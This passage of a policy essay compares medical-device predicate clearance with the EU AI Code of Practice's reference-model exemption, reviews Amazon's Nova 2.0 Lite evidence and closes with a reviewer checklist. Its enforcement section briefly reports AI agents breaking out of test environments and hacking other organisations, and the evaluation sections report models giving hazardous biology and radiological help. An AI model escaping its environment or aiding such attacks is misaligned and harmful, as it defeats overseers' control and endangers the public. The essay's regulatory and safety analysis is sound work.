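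That ratio doesn't show that the predicate caused the trouble. Some kinds of device may be more dangerous than others, and a recall may prompt closer scrutiny of related products. But a regulator doesn't need to know the cause to use a recalled predicate as a warning sign.

Everhart, Sen and Stern (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, studied devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. MedTech Dive reported that those citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled. Devices that cited several predicates also had more recalls, which fits the hip case. Devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls. Faults in an old product that people still use have had time to appear, so its age may count in its favour.

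### The defence of clearance, and the reforms

Most cleared devices cause no serious trouble. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, followed every device that came to market through either route from 2008 to 2017, until the end of 2019:

| Route | Devices | Any recall | Class I recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 28,246 | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Premarket approval | 310 | 27.1% | 5.2% |

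An earlier analysis found that 71% of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 concerned cleared devices. This is often misread as evidence against clearance, but about 99% of the devices in the table came through that route. The table doesn't show that clearance is safer either, because approved devices are riskier by definition and regulators watch them more closely. Recall counts also depend on people reporting problems. And 0.8% of 28,246 is still 216 devices with the most serious kind of recall.

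Full approval would also be expensive. The FDA cleared about 2,825 devices a year in that decade and approved about 31, so requiring approval for every device would mean roughly 90 times as many approvals. Even then, trials would miss some problems. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reported that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over a decade had serious recalls, and that almost nothing known before approval consistently predicted which ones. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked on the Everhart study, said in Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) that clearance "energizes innovation and competition" but needs more guidance. The Institute of Medicine had found no data that could settle whether clearance helps or hinders innovation.

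Reform has been slow. In 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products performed in patients. In 2014 it moved to put meshes for one pelvic condition in the high-risk class, which requires full approval. It also opened an alternative route, described in Citeline's *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway*, that lets a maker meet agreed performance standards instead of comparing its device directly with a predicate.

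A 2018 proposal would have retired predicates more than ten years old. According to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA 510(k) Predicate Best Practices*, industry groups objected that a predicate's age doesn't indicate how safe it is, and the FDA dropped the proposal. The later finding on older predicates suggests the groups were at least partly right.

In 2023 the FDA drafted advice that companies should choose a predicate that was tested with well-established methods, performs at least as well as expected, and has no unresolved safety problems or design-related recall. Three years later the advice still wasn't final, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it as "under construction". In February 2026 the agency proposed exempting a list of moderate-risk devices from this review.

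### What carries over to AI models

Comparisons between AI models also need an anchor, and long chains of small changes pose the same danger. The European railway rule shows that a regulator can count small changes together, and the mesh study shows why someone should keep a public record of the whole chain.

AI developers can also split the predicate, by comparing a new model with different existing models for different abilities. Anthropic's use of several reference models for Claude Sonnet 5 was probably harmless, because Opus 4.8 was comparable or stronger in most domains. But suppose a new model matches one existing model's knowledge of biology and another's ability to work alone for days. Both comparisons could be correct even though no existing model has both abilities, and a person trying to make a weapon might need both. The developer should therefore name at least one reference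 model that is as strong as the new one in every relevant domain, or test the combination directly.

The requirement that the earlier product have a record in use is much harder to transfer to AI models. Under the French two-year rule, a developer releasing a model in December 2026 could not cite a reference model released after December 2024, and few customers want a new model that is no better than those of 2024. The rule would in effect forbid the inherited-safety argument for most releases. A developer whose reference model was newer would need to do a full assessment instead.

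Medical devices also have narrow uses, and doctors can count their failures. Among 300 patients with the ASR XL, about 39 would need repeat surgery within five years, compared with about 9 for hip implants in general. A registry can reveal a difference of that size because it records who received which implant and who needed another operation. Nobody has a comparable list of the people who tried to misuse an AI model. A general-purpose model also has no fixed intended use that a reviewer could compare with an earlier model's.

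A hip implant that works better is usually safer, so a device maker wants to beat its predicate, the earlier device used for comparison. An AI developer also wants to beat its previous model, but some of the abilities it improves are dangerous, and the comparative argument requires that the new model be no better at those. The improvements that make a new model worth selling are therefore often a reason to doubt the comparison.

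Finally, under the European railway regulation, the inability to undo a change is one reason to do a full risk assessment, and that reason would apply to every open-weight release.

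## Applying the European Union's test step by step

The European Union's rules on the most dangerous AI risks include a version of the comparative inability argument. Appendix 2 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out when a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, and which duties it may then skip.

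The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Code, although this is not conclusive proof. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few developers whose models are advanced enough to carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

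A signatory normally runs a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and adds protections if they aren't. These risks must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation. Appendix 2 applies to each risk separately, so a new model can be "similarly safe or safer" for cyberattacks and still need the full assessment for CBRN harm.

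### Which models can serve as the reference

The Code calls the earlier model a "safe reference model". It has to meet three conditions:

1. **Assessment or date.** Either the model went on the market before 10 July 2025, or it completed the full assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) received the report on it.
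2. **Visibility.** The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. **No grounds for doubt.** Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

Developers automatically meet the visibility condition for their own models. They automatically meet it for another company's model only if they have everything they would need to assess it fully, including the weights. A rival's closed model will almost never qualify this way. An open-weight model comes closer, but developers can't tell from the weights how its maker trained it.

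These conditions make Appendix 2 an inherited-safety rule. A company can't satisfy it by pointing out that people can already download a model as capable as its own. GLM-5.3, for example, came out in August 2026, so it could serve as a reference only after a full assessment and a report to the AI Office. Its maker, Z.ai, is not on the list of signatories.

The test is weakest where it lets a model qualify as the reference by its release date, because nobody may ever have assessed that model. This brings back the problem of a chain of comparisons that doesn't start from an assessed model. The condition about grounds for doubt helps less than it seems to, because a developer that never looked for problems will have little reason to doubt the model's safety. The visibility condition does at least require the developer to know the old model's abilities and safeguards.

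The main limit of the date route is that the comparison model can't have been released after 10 July 2025, so the level of capability the route allows can't rise as models improve. A flagship model released in December 2026 will be far more capable than anything from before that date, which makes the route useful mainly for small, cheap models. But it also allows comparison with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic could not show to be below its capability threshold. The company could argue that Opus 4's stronger protections remove any grounds for doubt, but that would help only a new model with protections at least as strong.

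The Code is less clear about whether a model with "similarly safe" status can itself become a reference. If it can, the Code permits reference drift. The wording suggests that it can't, because a newer reference model must have completed the *full* assessment, and another clause in the appendix describes a model with the status as one that may have "exempted and/or reduced parts" of it. On this reading, a model that skipped outside testing can't serve as a reference. However, Samwald and colleagues don't spell this out, and a developer might reasonably read the wording differently.

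### What the new model has to show

The new model must meet three conditions of its own for the risk in question:

1. **No new scenario.** After working through the risk, the developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. **No higher scores.** On relevant light-weight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, the new model's scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
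3. **No other difference that matters.** The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The last condition covers much of what benchmarks miss. Elsewhere, Samwald and colleagues list sources of systemic risk that include the number of users, the release strategy, a model's ability to run many copies at once, and how easily someone can remove its guardrails. A reviewer can use that list to challenge a developer that has compared only test scores.

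The benchmark condition contains two allowances for a new model that scores slightly higher, one for measurement error and one for increases that don't matter. The Code gives no number for either. It also requires the developer to account for uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which has the opposite effect. The margin must be wider when the developer knows less about the reference model or when the tests are noisier. The developer can apply both the allowances and the margin by treating the comparison as a non-inferiority test. The Code doesn't prescribe this method, but its glossary mentions adequate sample sizes and statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation.

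The glossary defines "model" as a single version when models are compared, although in most of the chapter the word covers all the important versions of a model. A developer that compares the basic chat version of a new model with the reference has therefore shown nothing about a version that it has trained further or connected to a web browser.

### What the status earns

| Duty | Ordinary model | "Similarly safe or safer" model |
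|---|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluation before release | Required, unless the developer searches and finds nobody qualified | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Required | Not required for that risk |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Required for the company's most capable models, with a few exceptions | Not required, if the status holds for every identified risk |
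| Public summary of the report on the model | Required where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |
| Public summary of the company's safety framework | Required on the same terms | Not required, if all the company's models have the status |

The exemption from six-monthly reports makes less difference than it seems to, because a small model is rarely among a company's most capable and would usually be exempt anyway. The wording of the exemption from publishing a summary leaves unclear whether the status has to hold for every risk or only for one. Since the chapter is meant to be interpreted with the aim of reducing systemic risk, "every risk" is the better reading.

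The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must also give the AI Office a written justification of how both models meet their conditions. The public may never see this justification, so a company could rely on Appendix 2 for years without outsiders knowing. This makes it hard to say how often anyone has used the appendix.

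If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped. A developer that learns on 1 March 2027 that its reference model was unsafe, for example, has until 1 September. It can't simply keep selling a dangerous model until then, because another part of the chapter lets a signatory keep a model on the market only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, the signatory must restrict or withdraw the model.

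The chapter also contains one no-added-risk rule, which concerns theft. A signatory doesn't have to meet the chapter's security requirements for a model with capabilities inferior to those of at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. Each stronger open-weight release therefore exempts more closed models. The Code also doesn't state whether "inferior" means inferior in every domain, so a developer might claim the exemption for a model that is weaker overall but better at biology.

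### METR's example

METR, the non-profit that reviewed OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, has turned these rules into wording that a company could adopt. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written as if by an imaginary developer. For a model that meets the conditions, the developer may run lighter evaluations, cut back outside testing and monitoring for the risks concerned, and simplify its reporting. It still fully assesses every other risk, watches for unexpected abilities, and revises its decision if new information emerges.

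Companies should copy METR's framework with care. The developer in it accepts a reference model if it has no reason for concern "based on post-deployment monitoring or incident reports", which is narrower than the Code's condition. The Code covers any reasonable grounds for concern, which would include a worrying result from an outside laboratory. METR's framework does improve on the Code by adding differences in deployment to the list of things that can defeat the comparison. METR wrote that it did not believe the framework would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

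### A practice review: Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon has published enough about its Nova models for a reader to try the test. This is only an exercise, since Amazon did not claim "similarly safe or safer" status for Nova 2.0 Lite. Amazon instead assessed the model against its own thresholds and had outsiders review the results. The exercise also assumes that the models are advanced enough for the chapter to apply.

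Two earlier models could serve as the reference. Amazon launched Nova 1.0 Pro in December 2024 and the stronger Nova Premier in April 2025. A reviewer would still need to confirm that each was on sale in the EU before 10 July 2025, because the AI Act counts from a model's arrival on the Union market. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, give these scores on three biology tests:

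| Test | Nova 2.0 Lite | Nova Premier | Nova 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding the fix for a faulty laboratory procedure) | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| BioLP-bench (written answers about laboratory protocols) | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (solving problems in virology experiments) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The answer depends on which model is the reference. The new model scores 13 to 15 points higher than Nova 1.0 Pro on every test, which is clearly more than a negligible gain. On the virology test, it also scores above the human experts, who averaged 0.22, while Nova 1.0 Pro scored below them. Compared with Nova Premier, the new model is one point higher on two tests and one point lower on the third, so the two look equally capable.

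The Code lets the developer pick any reference model that qualifies, so picking the strongest is legitimate if that model really was safe. The evidence that Premier was safe is mixed. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, judged the model safe to release. But when the outside firm Nemesys Insights gave it 120 biology prompts, Premier refused only 17% of them outright. It answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that experts had marked as ones it definitely should not answer. The answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological weapons.

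A reviewer could accept Premier on that evidence, since the model was below the threshold. But Premier was close enough that a small gain in capability might put the new model over the threshold, and Nemesys called its own analysis limited and exploratory.

### What the three biology scores leave out

The one-point differences are much less certain than they look. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so by the formula for separate task sets, the data are consistent with Nova 2.0 Lite being up to 12 points better than Premier. BioLP-bench has 800 samples, which lowers the bound to about 4.5 points, but the samples cover only 11 protocols, so the true uncertainty is larger. Question-by-question results would tighten both bounds.

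The set-up probably did not clearly favour either model. Amazon reported the best result from Nova 2.0 Lite's three reasoning settings, which makes the new model look stronger and is the safer error. However, Premier's scores on the four tests included in both reports are the same in each report to two decimal places, which suggests that Amazon reused the old scores instead of retesting Premier with newer methods.

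A larger problem is that the comparison can't rest on the three biology tests alone, because the Code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm as a single risk and all relevant scores count. On a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, Nova 2.0 Lite scored 0.71 and Premier 0.66. Amazon would have had to show that this rise is negligible or doesn't materially raise the risk.

Nemesys's study of Nova 2.0 Lite, which had nearly 800 participants, found that the model was below the overall threshold but gave meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded with better filters and more monitoring. Nemesys had tested Premier only on biology, so these reports don't show whether the radiological help was new. If Amazon had claimed the status for this risk, the Code would not have required an outside evaluation, and this study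 might never have happened.

For the other three risks, the case is no better:

| Risk | What Amazon reported | Result against Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Nova 2.0 Lite solved 4 of 40 hacking challenges without guidance, and Premier 1. With guidance it was 6 against 3 | Higher scores. Chance could explain them, but the developer has to show that |
| Loss of control | Notes on how Nova 2.0 Lite handled AI research tasks, and METR's view that it is below Amazon's threshold | No side-by-side scores |
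| Harmful manipulation | Not one of the three areas that Amazon's framework covers | No evidence either way |

Amazon's report also leaves questions that no benchmark would settle. A custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite powers Nova Act, Amazon's service for automating work in a web browser. Amazon describes the report's results as indicative for that version too. Under the Code's single-version rule, the custom version would need its own comparison, and the browser would count as a new tool. Amazon also did not compare the models' prices, expected users, or capabilities after further training by an attacker. It did report that the new model handled dangerous questions about images of chemicals more safely than Premier, which counts in its favour.

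On the published evidence, Nova 2.0 Lite would not have qualified for the status for any of the four risks, although the biology scores alone would have suggested otherwise. Amazon was therefore right to assess it in full.

### Guidance and enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

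None of the enforcement reported by early December concerns a claim under Appendix 2. The most prominent cases are about AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

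The Commission also appears to have published no guidance on what "negligible" or "sufficiently wide" means. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets a different part of the chapter, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. A detailed checklist like the one in that document would be useful for Appendix 2.

Until that exists, the developer sets most of the terms of its own comparison. Martino Lena complains more generally that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions that companies partly set themselves, and that nobody requires them to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that regulators struggle to compare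 companies' biological evaluations because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The written justification that Appendix 2 requires could ease both problems if the AI Office insisted on numbers.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use national and international standards. METR's example draws on both that law and the Code, but it takes its rules about reference models from the Code, and the parts of SB 53 it uses contain nothing similar.

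### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer should work through these steps separately for each risk. If a step fails and the developer can't fix the problem, the new model needs the ordinary full assessment for that risk.

1. Write down the risk and the exact version of each model, with the tools it can use.
2. Confirm how the reference model qualifies. Ask for proof that it was on the EU market before 10 July 2025, or for the full assessment that the AI Office received.
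3. If the reference model relied on an earlier comparison, follow the chain back and add up the increases.
4. Check that the developer knows the reference model well enough. For another company's model, ask what it couldn't find out.
5. Look for reasons to doubt the reference model, such as incidents, near misses, outside test results and better elicitation methods since its assessment.
6. Read the new model's risk scenarios and look for any that the reference model could not have supported.
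7. Ask for every relevant benchmark the developer ran, including those it left out of the comparison. Check that the tests are still hard enough to show a gain.
8. Check that the developer ran both models afresh, with equal elicitation and with refusals removed.
9. Ask for the negligible margin, the reason for it, and the date when the developer fixed it. Compare it with the upper bound on the increase for each benchmark.
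10. For each score that rose by more than the margin, ask why the rise doesn't materially increase the risk.
11. Go through the other differences: design, tendencies, safeguards, tools, price, users, and whether people can download the weights.
12. Match the exemptions to the risks. The developer may skip outside evaluation only for risks that passed, and may stop its six-monthly reports only if every risk passed.
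13. Ask what would end the reference model's status, who is watching for it, and what the developer would do in the six months that follow.
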